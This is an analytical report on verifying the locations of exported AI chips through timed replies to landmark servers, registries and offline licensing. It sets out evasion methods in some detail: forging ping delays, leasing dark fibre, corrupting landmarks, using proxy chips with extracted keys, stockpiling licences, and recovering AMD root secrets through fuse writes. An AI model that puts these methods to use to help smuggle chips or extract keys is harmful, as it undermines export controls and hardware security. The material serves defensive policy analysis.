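Gill and colleagues simulated 2,500 attempts, using delays between 50 machines on the research network PlanetLab. Each machine tried to appear at 50 false locations while the other 49 acted as landmarks. For false locations in North America, the median miss was 1,143 km, or 671 km if the evader knew the formula the landmarks used to convert delay into distance. Machines in Canada appeared to be in the United States 65% of the time without the formula and 89% of the time with it.

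Added delay only enlarges the circles, so a suspiciously large overlap can reveal an evasion attempt. Gill and colleagues found that if the verifier discarded any result with an overlap of more than a million square kilometres, 36% of attempts would still get through, as would 74% of attempts to shift the machine's apparent location by less than 1,000 km. Evaders who knew the formula were more accurate but easier to catch, because it called for longer delays, and the verifier would discard 83% of their attempts.

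If all the landmarks were in North America, a machine in Europe could not appear to be there, because it would have had to shorten its delay to every landmark. Gill and colleagues therefore advise putting landmarks inside the region where evaders want to appear to be.

Adding delay also defeats a verifier who checks only whether the chip could be at its declared site. In an example from IAPS, a chip is in Kaliningrad but its owner has declared it in Gdansk, and a slightly late reply enlarges the area where the chip could be until it covers both cities. But making Canada plausible for a chip in South Africa would require so much added delay that the result would look absurd.

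Delaying replies fails against a verifier who presumes that the chip is in Russia unless a fast reply rules that out, so IAPS recommends a hard limit on response times. Honest owners would have to accept the same limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a device could deliberately slow its replies for privacy, as long as the measurement still confirmed the expected region.

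False alarms matter more with a hard limit, because if chips that haven't been smuggled regularly fail to meet it, a smuggled chip that fails will not stand out.

### Faking a shorter delay

An evader can shorten the delay measured by ordinary pings as well as lengthen it, contrary to what Gill and colleagues assumed. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2017), in *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation*, showed that some common ping programs write the sending time into the message and read it back from the reply, so the machine being measured can alter it. Other programs store the sending time locally but send messages so predictable that an evader can reply before they arrive.

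The researchers simulated 2,550 attempts by 51 evaders to fake their location against 122 landmarks around the world. With constraint-based geolocation, the median attempt missed the target location by 1,100 km, compared with 6,300 km for an evader who could only add delay in the way Gill and colleagues had modelled. More than 50 attempts landed within 100 km of the target. In one of these, the evader appeared about 15,000 km from its true position and 71 km from its target.

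Checking for overly large overlaps worked poorly against this attack. At a threshold of two million square kilometres, the verifier would have rejected 8% of honest machines and accepted 71% of forged positions.

As a remedy, Abdou and colleagues recommend that landmarks keep their own record of sending times and put unpredictable data in each message. A location check that times a signed reply to a fresh random number already does both. The weakness would return if a verifier used the signature to identify the chip but measured its distance with ordinary pings.

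### What dark fibre can and cannot do

An evader who can't fake a fast reply can try to speed up the real one by leasing dark fibre along a fairly direct route. IAPS estimates the rent for a single strand at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which comes to between $7,800 and $117,000 a month for Kaliningrad to Gdansk. IAPS calls these gross estimates and adds that many likely adversaries already have access to such cables, which would make the extra cost negligible. One strand could also carry the replies of every chip at a site, since each reply is tiny.

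In the Osaka case, the round trip from Shanghai takes 48.5 ms over the public internet, twice the one-way time in the table. A perfectly straight fibre would cut it to 13.6 ms. With a 20 ms limit, a chip in Shanghai would fail over the public internet but pass on a private line. With a 10 ms limit, it would fail on any fibre, while a chip that really was in Tokyo would just pass at 9.3 ms.

A straight radio or laser link could in principle cut the round trip to 9.1 ms. But IAPS points out that switching between fibre and another medium at each end also takes time, and here the evader would have less than a millisecond to spare.

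Dark fibre is more dangerous to a system calibrated on ordinary traffic, such as the one the IAPS memo proposes. Landmarks would ping each other and fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the observed pairs falling below it. This yields tighter estimates than the speed of light alone, but it assumes that the chip's connection is no better than most. Suppose the Osaka landmark converted delay to distance at the rate it observed on the Tokyo route. A chip in Shanghai on an ideal private line would then appear to be only about 580 km away, too close to be in China. The speed-of-light bound would correctly show that the chip could be up to 1,360 km away.

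IAPS's two documents differ on how serious a threat leased dark fibre poses. The 2024 report says that leasing it would probably not be much of a challenge for covertly or openly adversarial owners, and notes that researchers had not calculated how far it could shift an estimated position. The memo says that such attacks need significant resources and specialised knowledge, and risk detection when the verifier checks the route by other means. The 2024 report seems closer to the truth for a smuggler with a large cluster near a border, since the rent for a short line is modest.

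Those other means include traceroute, a program that lists the routers along a path, and the names of the routers it finds. An evader can manipulate both. Gill and colleagues found that location methods that used routes as well as delays did worse than those that used delays alone against a sophisticated evader, one who controlled a wide network and could invent routers inside it. The extra evidence gave the evader more to falsify. Records from independent internet providers, which IAPS also suggests consulting, would be harder to fake.

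### Sites near a border

The required time limit depends on the distance to the nearest prohibited location. IAPS lists three potentially problematic pairs of cities. For each pair, the table adds the RTT below which a measurement from a landmark in the first city would rule out the chip being in the second.

| Pair | Approximate distance | Limit by fibre | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
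| Gdansk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.67 ms |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |

Neither Singapore nor Kuala Lumpur is in China, so that pair matters only if the verifier wants to confirm the registered site or country. Gdansk and Kaliningrad are the hard case. The best reading in Alpay and Alpay's B200 test was 0.79 ms, which would have met the fibre limit for Gdansk but not the vacuum limit. That reading covered only the time a network port took to answer. If the GPU needed just one millisecond to sign, its reply would miss both limits even if the verifier were in the next room, unless the verifier could safely subtract the signing time.

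Landmarks would also have to be very close. On the Tokyo route, the measured bound was 2.3 times the true distance. If the same ratio held around Gdansk, a landmark 100 km from Kaliningrad could clear only chips within about 43 km of the landmark. The real figure may well be smaller, because Kohls and Diaz found that network noise has more effect over short distances.

IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks would be enough to cover the world. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from restricted countries, while parts of East Asia, Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for every major city. The memo recommends especially dense coverage around Taiwan and South Korea. For data centres close to a border, it suggests adding authenticated satellite positioning, such as the signed signals of Europe's Galileo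 system, though the owner would have to install an antenna.

With a registry in place, an evader who relies on these small distances must first buy chips for a declared site near where they will really run. Border cities would therefore be attractive addresses for front companies, and exporters have reason to check buyers there more carefully.

### False alarms in a large fleet

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when there are many chips. *Securing Internet geolocation* (AbdelRahman Abdou, APNIC, 2018) describes a system called Server Location Verification. The system picks three verifiers around a server's claimed position, and each pair uses response times to check whether the server is inside a circle between them. In about 200 trials on PlanetLab, it wrongly rejected 2.4% of true locations and accepted no false ones. With so few trials, the true rate of false acceptance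 could still be a percent or two.

Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 chips once a day, and 1,000 of them are in a forbidden country. The smuggled chips always fail because they are too far away to meet the time limit. Each of the 99,000 honest chips has a 2.4% chance of failing on any given day. On the first day, 2,376 honest chips fail along with the 1,000 smuggled ones, so about 70% of the alarms are false.

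The IAPS memo recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if they show a consistent pattern. The middle column below shows the effect of this rule if every failure is independent and due to chance. The last column shows the effect if 500 of the honest chips are instead at sites with permanently slow connections and fail every day.

| Failures in a row before an alarm | Honest chips flagged, if all failures are independent | Honest chips flagged, if 500 always fail |
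|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,376 | 2,864 |
| 2 | 57 | 557 |
| 3 | 1 | 501 |

Waiting for three failures nearly eliminates the false alarms caused by chance, and the verifier still catches all 1,000 smuggled chips, though two days later. It does little to reduce false alarms for the 500 chips on slow connections. Using the fastest of 20 pings has the same limitation. It filters out brief delays, but the same congestion may slow all 20 pings if they are sent within a few seconds, and sending more pings doesn't reduce the delay from a long cable.

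The IAPS estimate that more than half of honest checks might fail probably describes this second kind of error, since it came from comparing ping times between fixed places. If so, repeating the measurements would not reduce it much. The verifier would have to put landmarks closer to the affected sites or allow those sites more time to respond. Closer landmarks are safer, because a smuggler could also get the extra time by claiming to have a slow connection.

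## Simulations and incidents: what a compromised landmark server can do

Placing more landmarks near declared sites tightens the delay bound, but it also gives an evader more computers to attack. Anyone who controls a landmark can record whatever response time they like. IAPS notes that this might produce a steadier false location than tampering with network traffic, because congestion and routing no longer affect the recorded times.

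Suppose a chip's owner declares that it is in Singapore but runs it in Shenzhen. A corrupt landmark in Singapore sends the chip a challenge, waits at least 26 ms for the signed reply to arrive by fibre, and records the delay as 1 ms. The signature is genuine, but it proves only that the chip signed the challenge, not how quickly it replied. The owner therefore needs neither a stolen device key nor a proxy chip to fake the location.

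### False alarms and false alibis

A corrupt landmark could also record 60 ms for an honest chip that replied in 1 ms. This would cause a false alarm, but any honest landmark nearby can clear the chip by getting a fast signed reply from it.

A false short time is harder to refute, because an RTT gives only an upper limit on distance. If four honest landmarks in Singapore each measure 27 ms to the chip in Shenzhen, the readings show only that the chip is within 2,700 km by fibre. A chip in Singapore with a poor connection could produce the same readings. The honest readings therefore make the false 1 ms reading look odd but do not contradict it, and a verifier used to slow connections may not investigate the difference.

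Suppose there are five landmarks near the declared site, and the verifier accepts a chip if any of them gets a reply within 5 ms. The rule makes sense if every landmark is honest, since a single fast reply then settles the matter. But one corrupt landmark is enough to give every smuggled chip an alibi. Requiring more fast replies makes a false alibi harder and a false alarm easier:

| Fast replies required, out of five | Corrupt landmarks needed for a false alibi | Corrupt or silent landmarks needed for a false alarm |
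|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If an evader has a 5% chance of corrupting each of the five landmarks, and the chances are independent, the evader can defeat the one-reply rule 23% of the time and the three-reply rule about 0.1% of the time. But if one company runs all five landmarks and a single stolen password opens them all, the chance is 5% under either rule, so requiring extra replies doesn't protect against a weakness the landmarks share.

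The stricter three-reply rule fails honest chips more often. If each of five landmarks independently has a one-in-ten chance of receiving an honest chip's reply too late, the chip fails the one-reply rule once in 100,000 checks and the three-reply rule about once in 117.

### Wrong places, clocks and results

A landmark whose software and clock work correctly can also make a chip appear to be in the wrong place if the landmark itself isn't where the verifier thinks it is. The IAPS memo suggests renting landmarks from cloud providers, who can move a virtual server to another building or country. If the "Singapore" landmark were running in Shenzhen, the smuggled chip would reply within a millisecond and pass the check. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three landmarks, one of which reports a false position. A conventional calculation then places a device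 in Mexico when it is really in the United States.

Such errors also happen by accident. Alpay and Alpay noticed their wrongly registered probe only because its reading implied a signal travelling faster than light. A landmark moved to support an owner's false declaration would not produce such a reading.

Tampering with a landmark's traffic is less useful to an evader, because it can't beat the delay bound. The evader could instead impersonate the landmark. Internet networks tell one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic on a large scale. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube at home, announced routes that drew in YouTube's traffic from much of the world for about two hours. An evader who diverted traffic meant for a landmark's address could use that address to send false times to the authority. This would work only if the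 authority recognised landmarks only by their addresses. If each landmark signs its reports, the evader also needs the landmark's key.

Changing a landmark's clock can also shorten a measured RTT if the software subtracts two readings of the ordinary system clock. Someone who set that clock back by 21 ms during the exchange would turn 26 ms into 5 ms. If the landmark keeps the shortest of 20 measurements, this has to succeed only once. False signals from an internet time server don't affect a landmark that uses its processor's internal counter, because measuring an RTT requires only the elapsed time.

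A central server that collects the readings is a more valuable target than any single landmark. Whoever controls it can change a result, leave out a reading or edit a landmark's listed position. In the IAPS memo, landmarks sign their distance estimates and share them with one another, so an auditor with the copies could detect a changed estimate. To notice a missing estimate, the auditor would also need to know which landmarks should have taken part.

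### How many corrupt landmarks a system can tolerate

According to IAPS, Jiang and colleagues showed in 2021 that an adversary who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. That is enough to move a chip's apparent position from Qingdao to Seoul, but not from Shenzhen to Singapore. In simulations by Kohls and Diaz, adversaries had to control more than 20% of the servers to make results worse for honest servers, and more than 30% to get false locations accepted.

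These percentages apply to systems that combine many readings. A verifier who accepts any one fast reply can't rely on them for protection, and they are of little use for judging an attack concentrated on the few landmarks near one city.

Sheng and colleagues designed their protocol to give a guarantee even when some landmarks are corrupt. They worked at Witness Chain, a blockchain company, and wanted participants who don't trust each other to be able to verify one another's locations. The protocol assumes that nobody can forge signatures and that the share of corrupt landmarks stays below a chosen limit. It then works in four steps:

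1. Each landmark within 2,000 km of the claimed location exchanges signed messages with the device and converts the shortest RTT into a maximum distance.
2. For every compass direction, the system calculates how far from the claimed location the device could be according to each landmark.
3. It discards the smallest values in each direction, as many as the number of corrupt landmarks it is meant to tolerate, and keeps the next smallest.
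4. The largest value kept in any direction is the uncertainty, the furthest the device could be from where its owner says it is.

An honest landmark can overstate the distance but not understate it, if its conversion from delay to distance is safe. Values that are too small must therefore come from corrupt landmarks. If at most ten landmarks are corrupt and the system discards the ten smallest values, the next smallest can't be less than the true distance.

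This guarantee seems to fail when a chip doesn't reply to some landmarks. As published, the algorithm records a distance of zero for a landmark that gets no reply, and can proceed once most readings are in. Suppose there are 100 landmarks and the system tolerates ten corrupt ones. A smuggled chip could ignore ten honest landmarks, so that the ten readings the system discards are all zeros from those landmarks. A single corrupt landmark near the declared site could then supply the false value that the system keeps. Recording a missing reply as an unlimited distance would fix this.

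Sheng and colleagues tested the protocol on 450 measurement devices in the United States, using different numbers of landmarks. They also had 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba falsely claim to be in the United States. With a limit of 1,000 km on the uncertainty, the system rejected all the false claims. It also rejected some honest devices:

| Landmarks | Honest devices with uncertainty below 100 km | Honest devices wrongly rejected |
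|---|---|---|
| 22 | About 20% | About 20% |
| 37 | About 25% | About 15% |
| 450 | 45% | 5% |

Raising the limit to 1,500 km reduced wrongful rejections to 2% with 450 landmarks, but 10% of the false claims then passed.

All of these results assume honest landmarks. With 2% of the landmarks corrupt (nine of 450), Sheng and colleagues report an error rate of 12%. They obtained this figure by discarding a matching share of readings, so it mostly shows how tolerating corrupt landmarks affects the error rate for honest devices, not how the system performs under a real attack. They also describe discarding the highest uncertainty values in the test, whereas the protocol discards the lowest.

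They suggest the system could tolerate up to 10% if it ignored a 60-degree arc around the direction of greatest uncertainty. That may be acceptable for a blockchain, but it would be a bad idea for export control, because Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing all lie within one such arc as seen from Singapore.

The protocol also assumes that corrupt landmarks are scattered at random, but a government or hosting company would probably control a cluster. For example, a site in Singapore might have 60 landmarks within 2,000 km, six of them in the city. A system that tolerates 10% corrupt landmarks discards six values, usually from the six closest and most informative landmarks, even if all of them are honest. The result then depends on a landmark perhaps 300 km away, in Kuala Lumpur. A seventh landmark in Singapore would fix this, but an evader who corrupted all seven would control the result. For a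 defender, the number of honest landmarks near each site matters more than the worldwide total.

In later research, the landmarks check each other more closely. *GeoShield* (2025) describes a system for industrial control networks spread over several regions. Each region has one more measuring computer than the number expected to fail, so at least one should be sound. A computer that receives a timing message must forward it immediately, so the others can check whether the delay it reports is reasonable. But the method needs closely synchronised clocks. The evaluation also left out regions with highly unstable routes because these networks usually have dedicated lines, whereas export control would have to use the public internet.

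### Corrupted calibration

Corrupt landmarks can also distort the system's calibration before they time any chips. Both the IAPS memo and the protocol it draws on depend on this calibration. If a landmark reports a position further from the others than its true one, the network looks faster than it is. The system then overestimates distances, and more chips that report their true location fail verification.

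Sheng and colleagues simulated 400 landmarks, 20% of which doubled their claimed distances but left the delays unchanged. Discarding the readings with the highest ratios of distance to delay brought the calibration curve back near the correct one.

When every landmark is honest, though, the same filter discards genuine readings from the fastest connections, so the system may underestimate the distance to a chip with a fast private line. That error would help a smuggler. Sheng and colleagues compensate with a correction factor, 1.2 in their example, but a fixed factor can't guarantee safety against a connection faster than any in the calibration data.

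A verifier can avoid corrupted calibration by using the speed of light in fibre instead, but its location estimates will be less precise. In the test with 450 landmarks, the uncertainty was below 1,000 km for 95% of honest devices with calibration, but for only 67% with the speed of light in fibre.

### Who should run the landmarks

An attacker may not have to break into a landmark, because a government can order a hosting company to hand over a server, and an employer can tell an engineer to change a result. IAPS gives the example of landmarks in China, which would locate chips there more precisely but would be within reach of the Chinese military. Agents with physical access could read or alter a server's memory through its hardware connections, or recover data left in memory after cutting the power. Keeping landmarks out of forbidden countries can avoid the worst of this, but some would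 still have to be in permitted countries whose governments may value a data centre's business more than American export rules.

The IAPS memo proposes running landmark software in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, and using attestation to show that nobody has changed it. Jiang and colleagues used Intel's version, SGX, on both the landmark and the device it was checking. But attestation doesn't show where a server is, and the enclave still needs a trustworthy clock. ReliableBox, a 2021 scheme for verifying stored data, relied on enclave clocks. Correia (2024) marks it as deprecated because Intel removed trusted time from its SGX software for Linux. Even an unmodified program may therefore have to get the time from the operator's own system.

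Landmarks that time each other can expose one that has moved, since a server in Shenzhen can't reply to one in Singapore within 5 ms. They are much less likely to catch a landmark that gives other landmarks accurate times but falsifies those of a few selected chips. Spreading landmarks over several operators makes such falsification harder, as long as the verifier requires fast replies from more than one operator's landmarks. The operators should also use different internet providers, because O'Gara and colleagues warn that a provider who colludes with an evader could make attacks easier. Several landmarks on that provider's network could then fail together.

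Nvidia runs the servers for its own system. There is no public evidence that it has altered results, but a chipmaker that reports diversion may lose customers and invite scrutiny. In September 2026 CSET recommended that a trusted third party certified by BIS run both the landmarks and the reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would remove the commercial motive to alter results, but one intrusion or government order could still compromise the whole network. The third party would therefore do better to hire several independent hosts and let outside auditors keep the signed readings.

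The choice of operator matters more if chips stop working when they can't verify their location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that whoever controls the landmarks could then redefine the permitted area, or disable a particular chip by refusing to answer it. Among other remedies, it proposes hiding the chip's identity from the landmark and having chips trust landmarks run by several states. If a reply from any one of those states is enough, no single state can disable a chip, but any of them can falsely verify the location of a smuggled chip.

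## Calculations: disconnected chips and check-in intervals

A landmark can measure a chip's response time only if the chip responds. The simplest evasion is therefore to unplug the chip, which takes no stolen key, private cable or technical skill. The verifier then has to decide how long to wait before treating a missing response as suspicious, and what to do when that happens.

### Three ways to go missing

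Some chips never enrol, meaning that they never make a first check-in. A verifier needs a registry or the exporter's sales records to notice these chips, because they send no replies. They include the chips already smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the smuggled chips' combined computing power through 2025 equals that of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with a median estimate of 660,000. More chips may go unenrolled even if the Chip Security Act passes, because the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises this delay as far too long.

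Other chips check in from a permitted site and then stop. For these, the verifier at least knows where each chip was on a certain date and who had it.

An owner can also move a chip after a successful check and return it before the next one. Suppose checks are 90 days apart and moving a server takes two weeks each way. The chip could work in a forbidden country for about 60 days, return in time for its check, and leave again. Doing this with thousands of servers would be expensive and conspicuous, but moving a few dozen might escape notice. Challenges at unpredictable times, with a reply due within a day or two, would prevent it. A single check at installation would miss every later move, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends locating chips once and then monitoring them continuously.

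### Innocent reasons for silence

Chips in transit or storage have no power, and there can be many of them. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China.

Some installed chips also don't respond, because they are under repair or run on networks that their owners deliberately isolate from the internet. O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading AI developers want this isolation to protect their models from theft. Firewalls can have the same effect by accident because they typically block the messages that landmarks send. According to the IAPS memo, owners are expected to reconfigure their networks to let these messages through.

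Retired chips permanently stop checking in. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% a year needed replacement. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would lose 45 chips a year. If nobody reported them as retired, the verifier would list 200 dead chips as missing after about four and a half years. The rate is only a rough guide, because it amounts to about five replacements a year among the 1,056 GPUs studied.

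### How long a smuggler has

Suppose a chip must check in every *T* days, and the verifier waits a further grace period of *G* days before raising an alarm. A smuggler who unplugs the chip just after a check-in and needs *M* days to move and reinstall it can then use it unnoticed for

*T* + *G* − *M* days

The table uses an *M* of 14 days and compares the result with a 90-day training run. The last column shows the burden on honest owners, assuming they take 1,000 of every 10,000 chips offline each year without telling the verifier. These absences last 30 days on average and follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are long.

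| Check-in interval | Grace period | Unnoticed use | Share of a 90-day run | Honest absences flagged per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | None | None | About 940 |
| 7 days | 7 days | None | None | About 630 |
| 30 days | 14 days | 30 days | One third | About 230 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 106 days | All of it | About 20 |

Weekly checks with a week's grace would expose the chip at about the time it was ready to start work. Quarterly checks would let the smuggler finish the run with 16 days to spare. But the weekly schedule would flag roughly 30 times as many legitimate absences as the quarterly one. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS request checks "periodically" but don't specify an interval, although it largely determines what a smuggler can gain.

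Chips that never enrol can go undetected for longer, because the first deadline has to allow for shipping and installation. Suppose a front company receives 500 chips a month and diverts them all. If the verifier allows 90 days for the first check-in and 30 days' grace, the company can collect four shipments, or 2,000 chips, before the first alarm. An exporter could limit the loss to 500 by holding back each shipment until the previous one had checked in, but this would also delay shipments to honest buyers.

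Losses of this size add up across buyers. Scher and Thiergart warn that a large training run could be split across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

### The odds that a silent chip is a smuggled one

In an invented example, 9,700 of 10,000 exported chips check in on time. Of the 300 silent chips, 200 are silent for innocent reasons and smugglers have diverted the other 100. A silent chip therefore has a one-in-three chance of having been diverted, compared with one in 100 for a chip picked at random from all 10,000. This result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If smugglers had diverted only ten chips and 200 were still silent for innocent reasons, the chance would fall to about one in 21.

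A registry makes diverted chips easier to identify if owners have to explain absences. The IAPS memo includes a duty to report events such as resale and decommissioning, and a verifier could extend it to repair and storage. If owners report 180 of the 200 innocent absences and smugglers report nothing, 120 chips remain unexplained, and 100 of those are diverted.

Smugglers can also file reports, so the lower two rows of the table assume that they invent an explanation for half of their chips.

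| Group of silent chips | Innocent | Diverted | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All silent chips, no reports | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Unexplained, if smugglers report nothing | 20 | 100 | 83% |
| Unexplained, if smugglers explain half | 20 | 50 | 71% |
| Explained, if smugglers explain half | 180 | 50 | 22% |

The explained chips now include half of the diverted ones, so the verifier can't ignore them, but it doesn't have to check them all. If it picked 23 of the 230 explained chips at random and demanded to see them, it would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one that the owner could not produce.

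Some explanations for a chip's failure to check in are easier to test than others. After a genuine resale, the chip should check in from its new owner's site. A repair should leave a record with the manufacturer, and an owner of 10,000 chips who reported 300 breakdowns in a year would need to explain why so many had failed. Claims that a chip is in storage or on an isolated network are harder to test, because the chip would stay silent indefinitely even if the claim were true. A verifier would have to send an inspector or ask for the chip itself.

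Regulators can also look at which chips go silent together. Chips usually break one at a time, whereas a smuggler is likely to unplug whole racks. IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper rather than individual chips. If the 100 diverted chips all came from one buyer and went silent in the same week, they would stand out from 200 chips that went silent for innocent reasons across 50 sites. A patient smuggler could unplug the chips a few at a time, but delivery would be slower.

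### Investigating or switching off

An alarm by itself doesn't stop a chip from working. CSET judges that location verification would help enforcement mainly by generating leads for physical inspections. An investigation might stop further sales to the buyer or lead to a prosecution, but a chip already running in Shenzhen would probably stay there, and the check-in interval would determine only when the authorities found out about it.

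To investigate, the verifier also needs some leverage over the owner. While Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was voluntary, a customer whose chips never appeared in it broke no rule. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a new requirement that changes this for foreign cloud operators.

The harsher option is for a chip to stop working when it can't verify its location. In its memo, IAPS also describes a milder option, in which the chip loses some of its capacity to exchange data with other chips until its owner resolves the problem. Either measure would affect honest owners unevenly. Locking a spare chip in a warehouse does no harm, but a hospital or bank with an isolated network could lose a working system. IAPS would allow such measures only after the checks had been thoroughly validated for accuracy and security.

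A chip that a smuggler has disconnected from the network can't receive a command to shut down. It therefore has to stop by default and keep working only while its owner supplies fresh permission.

### Offline licensing

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a way to do this called offline licensing. Each licence is a small file that allows one particular chip to do a limited amount of work. It contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's operations. A regulator signs it with a secret key.

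The chip handles licences in four steps:

1. After secure boot, it looks in its memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is valid.
2. If it finds no such licence, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
3. If it finds one, it records the number as used and adds the allowance to an internal meter.
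4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second, the licence lasts just under a week, so each chip would need 14 licences for a 90-day training run.

The chip never needs an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre can email a list of chip identities to the regulator and carry the licences in on a storage device. A chip sitting in a warehouse doesn't use up its allowance, because the meter counts cycles rather than days. According to O'Gara and colleagues, Intel already sells some processors on a similar principle through its On Demand scheme, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain features.

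A licence doesn't show where a chip is, but Petrie lets the regulator decide what an applicant must prove, which could include a fast reply to a landmark. Licensing limits how long a smuggler can use a disconnected chip, because the chip stops working when its allowance runs out instead of lasting until it wears out.

### How an evader could get round a licence

The cheapest method is to lie on the licence application. A front company can claim that its chips are on an isolated network in Malaysia and request licences for them by email. If the regulator requires a timed reply, an evader with an extracted device key can use a proxy chip in Malaysia to pass the test, then send the licence to the real chip in China. Licensing therefore does not fix a location check that the evader can already beat.

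Chip owners could also stockpile licences. An owner who saved 14 one-week licences could ship the chip abroad and complete a 90-day run there. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. This would also restrict honest owners, who may want a reserve in case the regulator is slow to issue new licences.

An evader would gain even more by using one licence repeatedly. The chip's record of used numbers prevents this, unless the owner can restore an older copy of the memory that holds it. Petrie prefers to keep the record in fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it burned one per licence and had to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days with 100 fuses, or two months with 30. A smuggler would also benefit from the longer period.

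Restarts make the shortage worse. In Petrie's simplest design, switching off the chip cancels the rest of the current licence, so every restart uses up another. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it. That needs no lasting record, but an isolated site would have to contact the regulator after every power cut.

Other attacks target the chip rather than the licence. An evader might interfere with the meter's wiring, find a way of computing that avoids the usage check, disable the part that halts the chip, or load firmware with no licence check. Petrie proposes using several meters that check one another, and attesting that the chip can no longer run older firmware. Theft of the regulator's key would be worse, because whoever held it could issue licences for every chip in the world.

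Petrie accepts that a firmware-only version would be vulnerable to physical attacks, but argues that these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That hope seems reasonable for attacks on wiring but weaker for software flaws, because an evader who finds a flaw can use it on every chip with the same firmware.

### The off-switch objection

Critics can fairly call offline licensing a remote off-switch, because a regulator can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. Petrie presents this ability to revoke access as an advantage, and suggests that regulators could also delay licences more broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in an AI system, which goes well beyond catching smugglers.

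The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware". The campaign group replies that timed location checks can't disable anything, and that the bill rules out reading it as a requirement for kill switches. That is a good defence of location checks, but it doesn't apply to licensing.

Unlike with a shutdown command, nobody can use a licence to stop a chip instantly. This difference matters more the longer the licence lasts. With week-long licences, a customer in a dispute with the US government would have at most a week before its chips stopped, unless it held more licences in reserve. Year-long licences would give the customer time to appeal or find other chips, but would also let a smuggler use chips for up to a year.

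The danger of abuse also depends on who signs the licences. O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much central control over chips could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom. Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from chipmakers, who have a commercial interest in them, and suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three. A licence then couldn't be produced with one stolen key or blocked by one hostile regulator. But if all three regulators answered to the same government, a foreign customer would gain little protection.

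Customers are more likely to accept such terms when they could not otherwise buy the chips. Petrie expects licensing might let manufacturers sell to buyers whom export controls now exclude, and O'Gara and colleagues see a use for it in countries with a high risk of theft or diversion. A buyer in Germany who can already get unrestricted chips would have little reason to agree.

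## Laboratory attacks: extracting the keys that identify a chip

Timed checks and location-based licences both fail if an owner can copy the device key, because a proxy in Singapore can then answer every challenge while the GPU trains models in Shenzhen.

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record of anyone extracting a device key from a data-centre GPU. Researchers have extracted comparable keys from server CPUs, twice with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

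### Routes to a key

Attackers can get at a hardware key through several physical effects:

- A processor constantly exchanges data with separate memory chips, and an attacker can tap the connection. Encryption hides the data but may still reveal patterns.
- A brief disturbance to the power supply or clock, or a laser pulse, can make a processor skip a security check. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how Buhren and colleagues used voltage faults in 2021 to load their own firmware onto three generations of AMD processors and extract the secrets behind their attestation keys.
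- Power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the data a chip is processing, so measuring them can reveal a key while the chip is using it. Shen and Qin cite attacks that recovered cryptographic secrets from the power readings that AMD processors report about themselves.
- Laser scanning microscopes and focused ion beams can examine the silicon itself. Tee and Happel name both as tools that might extract a GPU's keys.

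A software flaw can make this equipment unnecessary. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors without opening the machine. Their attack requires full control of the host, which a chip's owner already has. They ran their own code on the security processor by using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the secret, but not writes. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Shen and Qin tried to set each bit to 1 in turn, restarted the machine, and checked whether the keys derived from the secret had changed. If they had, the bit had been 0. At an assumed five minutes per restart, testing all 256 bits would take about 21 hours.

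AMD designed its keys so that one stolen from old firmware would be useless for newer versions. But anyone with the root secret can calculate the key for every version, so updating the firmware doesn't help. The method also sets every bit of the processor's own secret to 1, so the original identity survives only in the attacker's copy. This would suit a smuggler using the method on a GPU, who needs the chip only to compute.

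### TEE.fail

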